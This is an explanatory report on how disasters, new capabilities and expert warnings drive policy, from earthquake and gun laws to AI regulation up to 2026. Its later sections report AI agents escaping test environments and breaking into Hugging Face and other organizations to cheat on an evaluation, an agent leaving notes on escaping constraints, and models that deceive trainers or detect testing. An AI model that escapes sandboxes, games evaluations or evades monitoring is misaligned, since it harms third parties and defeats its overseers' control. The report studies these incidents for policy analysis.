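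Hurricane Andrew in 1992 shows that a large enough disaster can partly make up for weak organization. The storm exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building rules in southern Florida, and the state tightened both the rules and their enforcement. But Florida did not create its program to reduce hurricane losses until 1999.

Birkland's list traces each earthquake law back to an earthquake, so it leaves out earthquakes that led to no law. The testimony is better evidence because it is counted whether or not Congress passed a law.

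### Gun laws after mass shootings

Countries with frequent disasters differ from other countries in many ways, any of which might explain their policies. Mass shootings in the United States come closer to an experiment, since nobody can predict which state will have one next year. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses this unpredictability. It covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, along with 169 mass shootings. It includes only shootings that killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the killer, and had no connection with gangs or other crime.

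Their method compares the change in a state that has just had a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose one state went from 16 gun bills a year to 20 after a shooting, while similar states without one went from 16 to 18. The method would attribute two of the four extra bills to the shooting and the other two to whatever was happening nationally.

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3 percent. This is a large response, given that mass shootings cause about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths. The researchers roughly estimate that one death in a mass shooting has as much effect on bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. News coverage is a plausible reason, since each hour of gun-related evening news after a shooting was associated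 with about 13 percent more bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the deaths themselves.

The laws that legislatures enacted depended on which party controlled them. Under Republican control, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in that number under Democratic control, and no significant increase in laws tightening restrictions under either party. Each party thinks its own approach protects people. After a gunman killed students at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed teachers to carry guns in schools, and a Republican legislator argued that this would let "the good guys" stop an attacker. Still, supporters of stricter control usually saw more debate after these shootings but very few of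 the laws they wanted.

The doubling starts from a low base, because the average state passed only one loosening law every four years. The researchers paid people who did not know the study's purpose to classify the laws. Two people read each summary, and they disagreed about almost half, so the results on whether laws were loosened or tightened use only 37 percent of the laws. The estimates for tightening laws are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. After shootings that killed ten or more people, states controlled by either party passed more tightening laws, but only 11 state-years of data support that finding. The method also cannot detect a response that occurred in every state at once, which matters for shootings that shock the whole country.

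Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. Yet Republican legislatures moved further from gun control. One explanation is that their supporters were better organized. According to research that Luca and colleagues cite, groups favoring gun control had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this to change as better organized campaigners arrived with specific policies to promote. His forecast fits what happened with earthquakes.

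### Why politicians prefer relief to prevention

Politicians' preference for relief partly reflects what voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief or on disaster preparedness, using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time so that its usual party loyalties would not distort the result, and they also removed national swings.

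Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Voters were ignoring a very good investment, because they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages, and the next dollar might achieve less if the government had already funded the best projects. But between 1985 and 2004 it spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness, so many useful projects probably remained.

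The effect of disaster spending on votes depended more on who received the money than on voters' shortsightedness. Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, helped the president's party; money for clearing debris from public places did not. Preparedness mostly pays for things that everyone shares, such as flood control, so it has the same political disadvantage. The evidence for shortsightedness is poor, because even preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term won no votes.

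However, administrations sent more relief money to counties that had already supported them. Healy and Malhotra control for a county's previous vote, but their estimate is too high if money also went to places where the president was becoming more popular for other reasons.

In their data, relief spending rose significantly when damage in a county rose, but preparedness spending did not. A president who understands the incentives will therefore respond to a disaster quickly and generously but do little to prepare for the next one.

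### Reconciling the statistics with the case histories

These studies do not contradict the histories of the 1962 drug law or the Chernobyl treaties, because an average close to zero can include a few large effects. If a severe disaster raised the policy score by half a point in one country out of ten and did nothing in the other nine, the average would rise by only 0.05. In the low- and middle-income countries that Nohrstedt and colleagues studied, changes in the score had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a comparison between two groups of about 40 such countries would usually miss a difference of 0.05. Their results make a large and regular effect unlikely, but occasional large effects remain quite possible.

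These statistics are a reason to assign lower odds that any particular disaster will change policy. The gun data suggest that a shocking event reliably brings more bills, but that the laws that follow depend on who is in power. A burst of bills after a serious AI incident would therefore be weak evidence that governments were about to adopt safety experts' proposals.

Even the rise in attention after a disaster may vary. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports significantly less interest in those during and after it. With so few storms, some of that difference may come from the storms themselves. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an event will get as much attention as a similar one did ten years ago.

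The two kinds of evidence mostly agree that preparation matters. Earthquake scientists, like Kefauver, had a proposal ready. The gun studies also indicate that a disaster can help the opposing side if that side is better organized or controls the legislature. The statistical evidence for the importance of preparation is limited because none of these researchers measured beforehand how well prepared the experts were and then tested whether that predicted the outcome.

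The studies measured bills, laws, spending, testimony and progress scores, which are closer to attention and adoption than to decision-making power. None of them counted how often a government gave experts the power to decide.

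## AI policy from 2016 to 2025 and the events that moved it

AI policy is too young for statistics like these. The next best method is to go through its main changes in order and check whether harm, a new capability or an expert warning came first in each case.

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the same danger. Governments mostly worried about other things. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a House of Lords committee that in 2018 judged the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines and recommended a voluntary code.

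### American strategy papers, 2016 to 2020

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined what caught the US government's attention. Schiff started with the 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government's AI website listed as key strategy papers, then dropped one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The remaining 63 ran to about 2,300 pages, and he labeled more than 4,100 of their paragraphs with codes for the problems, solutions, events and people they mentioned.

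Seven of Schiff's codes covered focusing events, a term he used more loosely than Birkland did. He called five of them "traditional": technical advances, AI's performance at games, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry or government, and experts' expressions of concern. The other two were protests and "scandals and disasters", which he called "transformative" because they concern AI's harm to society. He also calculated each code's share within each document so that a few very long reports could not dominate the results.

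Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Nearly 96 percent of the events mentioned were traditional. American officials very rarely wrote about harmful events, even though the press had covered self-driving car crashes, sexist hiring software and wrongful arrests. They also hardly mentioned warnings from people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

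Schiff was the only coder, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have sorted the paragraphs the same way. Nearly all the documents also came from the executive branch, and strategy papers are unlikely to discuss scandals at length. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that high-profile incidents did drive some early policy. Their examples are the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm for British visas, a law on AI in video job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Each of these measures covered only one use of AI, so harm may have influenced narrow rules but not national strategy.

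Experts had plenty of access in this period. They appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, often with detailed roles, but most came from government and industry. The most common "problem" in the documents was how to realize AI's benefits. As with the physicists of the 1940s, the government wanted experts who could help it build the technology.

### ChatGPT and the response of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the release as a carefully staged focusing event. They analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months. People with technical skills such as programming tended to post early and favorably, while those in writing jobs tended to post later and more skeptically. The discussion grew more critical mainly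 because skeptics joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

The release of ChatGPT shows that a shock can draw enormous attention without hurting anyone. But much of that attention was admiring, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute the differences in reaction to people's occupations and national cultures rather than to fear of catastrophe.

The new capability did not immediately change British policy. In March 2023, four months after the release, the government said in a white paper that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on models like the one behind ChatGPT. It also announced a £100 million taskforce, largely to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities.

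Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The three executives met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak the same month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. He also refocused the taskforce on safety under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter.

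Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes Britain's change of course to a perceived crisis over AI as a threat to humanity. The dates support this. The policy was still in place four months after ChatGPT's release, but it shifted about ten weeks after the white paper, once prominent people had publicly warned about where the technology would lead. No accident happened in between. GPT-4 also came out that March, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the new capability. Some of the people who persuaded Sunak ran AI companies, so this was partly a case of a government listening to industry.

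The focus on extinction had critics. An earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), reports that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, asked why developers didn't pause if they thought the technology was so dangerous. Cheung wanted regulators to give more weight to ordinary harms, such as damage to the press and to public debate.

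How far Britain changed course is debatable. Ritchie and colleagues say it kept a hands-off approach to regulation during this period. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The government changed what it studied and what it discussed with other countries, but left companies' obligations unchanged.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio testified alongside Russell at another Senate hearing in July. Congress passed no licensing law. President Biden instead issued an executive order, timed to coincide with the British summit. It required developers to tell the government when they trained systems more advanced than any then existing, and to report the results of their safety tests.

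The summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration on the risks of frontier models, and governments set up an international panel to report on the science. Britain turned its taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded its own. These steps followed warnings from experts, which a new capability had made easier to believe, and harm played almost no part in them.

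### Which changes gave experts standing power

| Change | What it allowed | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British AI Safety Institute | Government researchers test models that companies share | Renamed the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | Much the same | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Biden's executive order | Officials receive reports on training and safety tests | Rescinded |
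| EU rules for general-purpose models | Officials supervise developers, who have legal duties | In force |

The institutes gave safety researchers their first permanent place inside government. But the institutes' role was consultative, since they could test a model only when its developer gave them access and could not stop its release. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* was still urging governments to give such institutes formal powers for a crisis and roles that were "not just advisory".

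Only the European Union created lasting legal power over frontier models. Its AI Act was already going through the legislature when ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 lawmakers added provisions for general-purpose systems, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The act passed in March 2024. As with the 1962 drug law and the Chernobyl treaties, a draft was ready when attention rose, but this time the attention came from a product launch instead of a disaster. The power went to European Commission officials, not to the researchers who had signed the letters.

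Much of the American response disappeared after the 2024 election, though not because of any finding that AI was safer than experts had thought. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later removed "safety" from the institute's name. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had asked Congress to keep the institute. But Kara Frederick, a conservative technology specialist who became an assistant to Trump, had said "AI safety" was "radioactive" in some conservative circles.

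Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). He presented this as a matter of emphasis, and Ritchie and colleagues agree that the institute's basic aims did not change. The government retreated further on legislation. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a year after winning, the party had not delivered them. The mood had also changed. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat, but later described it to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution for government rather than a problem.

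Biden's order was fragile mainly because another president could cancel it with a signature. Its fragility is not enough to show that experts lose influence they gain without a disaster, because flood and earthquake specialists in the United States also lost influence under a new administration, after decades of disasters.

### SB 1047, the expert report and SB 53

In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk whose sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have required developers of the largest models to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut their models down (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.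 The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, which might have given experts some decision-making power.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance to the bill from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

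Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by how much money and computation their training took. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public false confidence. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and he worried about holding back an industry in which California had 32 of the 50 leading companies.

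Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he also noted that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days to address what he called "specific, known risks". In practice, he asked for more evidence when the danger was hypothetical. The veto therefore somewhat supports the view that harm makes action easier, though the industry's opposition could also explain it.

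Newsom then asked three experts for a report: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly argued against SB 1047 that August.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They reject the idea that only harm that has already occurred counts as evidence. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage, and they want policymakers to use modeling, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as well. They also describe new evidence since the veto. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and developers were reporting that their models might soon help novices make biological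 weapons. There were also more signs that models could deceive their trainers or detect when they were being tested.

The report took no position on any bill, but it favored public disclosure, whistleblower protections and evaluation by outsiders. Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January, and in July he expanded it to include disclosure rules based on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

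SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) credits the report and stresses that the federal government had failed to act. The law does not create a Board of Frontier Models or require developers to be able to shut a model down. The experts reached the level of adoption before the risk they addressed had caused a catastrophe, but nobody gained the power to stop a dangerous model.

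The second bill was much milder than the first, and it followed a year of new evidence and a respected report. All three probably helped. California's experience suggests that governments can adopt experts' proposals before harm occurs if those proposals mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

### The chatbot deaths and SB 243

Another AI bill took a very different path over almost the same months. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had long conversations about suicide with ChatGPT, died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in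 August.

| When | Catastrophic risk | Companion chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Setzer dies |
| September–October 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Setzer's mother sues |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | Padilla introduces SB 243 |
| April 2025 | | Raine dies |
| June 2025 | The expert report appears | |
| August 2025 | | Raine's parents sue |
| September–October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 (29 September) | Newsom signs SB 243 (13 October) |

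Newsom signed SB 243 about 19 months after Setzer's death and just under twelve months after Setzer's mother sued. Few people knew how he had died before the lawsuit. The signing came about six months after Raine's death and seven weeks after his parents sued.

SB 243 was already far along when the lawsuit over Raine's death was filed, so the lawsuit cannot have produced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the bill initially met opposition from many sides and attracted much of its support after his death. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case in August, and in September the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3. The first tragedy had prompted the bill, and Raine's death helped to pass it, much as the thalidomide story helped to pass Kefauver's bill.

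California's new law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Companies must also remind minors to take breaks and keep them from seeing sexually explicit images that the chatbot generates. Families can sue companies that break the rules. New York regulated these products earlier, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), although California politicians implied that their state was the first. The firm considers California the first state to require specific safety protocols.

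### Who gained a hearing

Parents gained the most influence. Garcia held a press conference with Senator Steve Padilla and testified at several hearings. His office's announcement, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, also quotes Jodi Halpern, a physician and professor of bioethics at Berkeley, who compared companion chatbots to addictive social media and called them a public health problem. A group that campaigns for AI transparency also supported the bill. The announcement does not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control.

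Even the child-safety groups did not get all they wanted. CalMatters (2025) reports that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight supported a stricter bill, AB 1064, instead of SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept chatbots away from children unless companies could show that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243.

In both Californian cases, the governor vetoed the stricter bill and signed one that relied largely on disclosure and company procedures. Real deaths led to a nearly unanimous vote for the chatbot bill, which became law in under nine months, while catastrophic-risk legislation took about twenty months and two attempts. Even so, the experts closest to the problem did not get their strongest proposal. SB 243 does let families sue, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so the deaths may have slightly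 strengthened the chatbot law as well as speeding its passage.

The chatbot deaths also test the idea that an incident helps only those whose warning it resembles. They clearly helped people who had warned about technology's risks to children, and the resulting rules closely match the harm. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI could have argued that a company unable to keep its chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager is unlikely to control a far more powerful system. But legislators treated the deaths as a new case of a problem they knew from social media, for which campaigners and draft remedies already existed.

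Concern about chatbots may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general, since SB 53 became law two weeks before SB 243, but the evidence for this is slight. Newsom's announcement of SB 53 does not mention the deaths, and the bill had its own sponsor and expert report. The best candidate for a wider effect is AB 316, a less famous law in the child-safety package. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the law, which stops anyone who develops, alters or uses an AI system from escaping liability by claiming that the system acted autonomously. That rule would matter a great deal if an AI agent ever did serious damage on its own, but the announcement does not link it to a particular death.

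## Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, April to August 2026

An AI agent attacked another company on its own in July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed that package of laws. By then the Trump administration had already started to intervene in the release of new models, after one that had not attacked anyone alarmed banks and security officials.

### A model that worried the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more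 than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). A week later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said regulators had to work out quickly what the model meant for them. He said one might have thought events in the Gulf were the latest big challenge until the news about Anthropic, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to talk about the Middle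 East, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

Officials at first had to take the seller's word, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. Haas had allowed that a finding can sometimes have the same effect as a disaster, and Mythos is a good example.

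In Britain the alarm led mostly to warnings. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury jointly warned that frontier models could already outperform a skilled human hacker, and do so faster and more cheaply, as the law firm CMS reported in *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Two weeks later, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority were telling firms to strengthen their defenses but did not want to regulate AI in finance because the technology was changing too fast. By July the Bank was planning a consultation on how banks manage cyber risk, according to the trade body UK Finance (2026).

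### The June executive order

The American government went further. Kahn and Forlini write that its hands-off approach changed when Mythos debuted, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by praising his administration's removal of regulation but then states that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

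Much of the order is about computer security. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military, intelligence and civilian government networks. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry, where companies and agencies could divide up the search for software flaws and decide which fixes to release first.

For frontier models, officials had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days. The government gets this access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Under the order, none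 of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The companies could accept this. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reported that industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow their releases, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the order.

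The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. But the new order is about security against hackers and largely leaves out the older concern with making models act as people intend. It also provides no new money and leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. Safety researchers had wanted governments to test models before release, and they got voluntary testing for one kind of danger. This fits what Haas calls the political view of expertise, since the administration already wanted to defend its networks and stay ahead of rivals.

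### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any power to license models, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public version of the technology with stronger safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

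Kahn and Forlini report that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to issue such directives, but wanted Congress to define that power in law, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

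On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for grading how serious such workarounds are. OpenAI also delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model until 9 July at the government's request.

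For eighteen days, officials had the power to decide, the highest of the four levels of influence, and they used it without any report that either model had hurt someone. That counts against the claim that governments never act before harm, though less clearly than the 1978 spray-can ban does, because hackers had already done real damage with other AI models. It is also poor evidence that governments defer to experts, since nobody outside the government could see what technical advice, if any, informed the order.

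### The breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and moved through it over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and data that its users download. It had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had seen customers' data. It did not yet know whose system had attacked it.

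Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the system was its own. The company had been measuring how well its agents could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". A week later it added that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services.

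OpenAI said in its statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the think tank IAPS, puts the first escape attempts at around 9 July, the attack at 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's first evidence of the escape at 18 or 19 July. If those dates are right, OpenAI may well have identified its own agents, but only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly.

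### How well the breach fits the definition of a focusing event

The breach surprised everyone outside OpenAI, but the company may have had warning signs. State attorneys general later cited press reports of an agent that left notes on how to escape internal constraints, and of earlier tests in which monitoring had become disconnected. If those reports are accurate, OpenAI would find it hard to blame the breach on bad luck.

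It also looked rare until Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration that left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

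Within a week, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). These incidents made the breach look less rare, which could weaken its effect on policy. But if O'Donovan is right about accumulated experience, several incidents may do more to open a policy window than one.

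The breach counts as visible harm mainly because of what it revealed. It did little damage, but if agents can leave a test environment and break into a company to cheat on an evaluation, more capable agents could plausibly do worse.

The condition that the breach meets least well is that harm should fall on an identifiable community. Bereaved parents testified for the chatbot bills, but no comparable witnesses emerged from the breach. The main victim was a company, Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked the OpenAI team and called the attack's autonomy "quite mind-blowing". Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese model that it could run itself. Delangue told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without such restrictions, a conclusion that few safety researchers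 would welcome.

The last condition is that policymakers and the public learn of the event together, and they more or less did. Law enforcement knew about the attack before the public, but Congress seems to have learned the cause from OpenAI's statement, as the public did. That depended on OpenAI choosing to disclose it. Google learned in July that its Gemini models had broken into real companies' systems during tests but disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

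### A bill, letters and a subpoena

The first bill came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so if a system was capable of catastrophic harm. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and to models that took at least $100 million of computing to train, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Much of the work on the bill was probably done before OpenAI's statement, since two days is very little time to write one. A mandatory off switch had already appeared in California's SB 1047 two years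 earlier.

On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee on cybersecurity announced that they had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. Their polite letter, dated 31 July, raises "serious questions" about how OpenAI monitors its tests but also says that safety, security and innovation must coexist (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

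Fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent Altman a much harsher letter the same day. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, they accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop all tests of this type until it could show that it could run them safely. Developers and governments use such tests to find out what a model can do, so a long halt might have left officials knowing less about the danger that worried them.

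More letters followed. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August, two days after the company's disclosure. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in demanding OpenAI's logs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). The first legally binding demand came two weeks later, when Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

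Compulsion mattered because existing law required little reporting. Covino and colleagues think the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds of state frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53. Legislators had adopted proposals from an expert report in SB 53, yet OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about an incident like this without breaking that law.

### Incidents that drew little response

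Washington barely reacted to several earlier incidents that had more victims or involved nearly the same behavior. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a newsletter essay written in early August, lists four of them.

| Incident | Human role | Reported harm | Who made it known | Response in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state-backed campaign (reported November 2025) | Hackers supervised Claude, which did 80–90% of the work | Several successful intrusions | Anthropic | Front-page news and a hearing |
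| Mexican government agencies (December 2025 to February 2026) | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT for about 75% of the work | Hundreds of millions of records stolen from nine agencies | Security firms | Almost none |
| Mythos Preview leaves its test environment (April 2026) | A simulated user told it to escape | None reported | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Almost none |
| JadePuffer ransomware (July 2026) | Apparently none during the attack | Extortion | A security firm | Almost none |
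| Hugging Face (July 2026) | None during the attack, which nobody intended | Internal data and credentials taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A bill, several letters and a state subpoena |

The hearing that followed the Chinese campaign also covered quantum and cloud computing. Two House subcommittees held it jointly under the title *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*.

The amount of harm does not explain the difference. The Mexican thefts included taxpayers' financial records and the records of domestic violence victims, and the attacker took administrative control of the Jalisco state government's computer systems. Attackers also used Claude to break into a large city's water utility, where the model, without being asked, identified the systems that run the physical equipment as a target. If visible damage were what made officials listen, these attacks should have influenced them most.

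Autonomy better explains why the Hugging Face breach drew attention. Covino and colleagues call it the first known case in which an AI system picked its own target and carried out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. But JadePuffer also seems to have run its attacks from start to finish, and few people in AI policy noticed. The better distinction may be that criminals, whom people already know how to deal with, wanted JadePuffer to attack, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

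The Digital Spirits essay also partly credits the story itself, which sounded like science fiction coming true. That is plausible but hard to test, because we tend to judge how good a story was by how far it spread.

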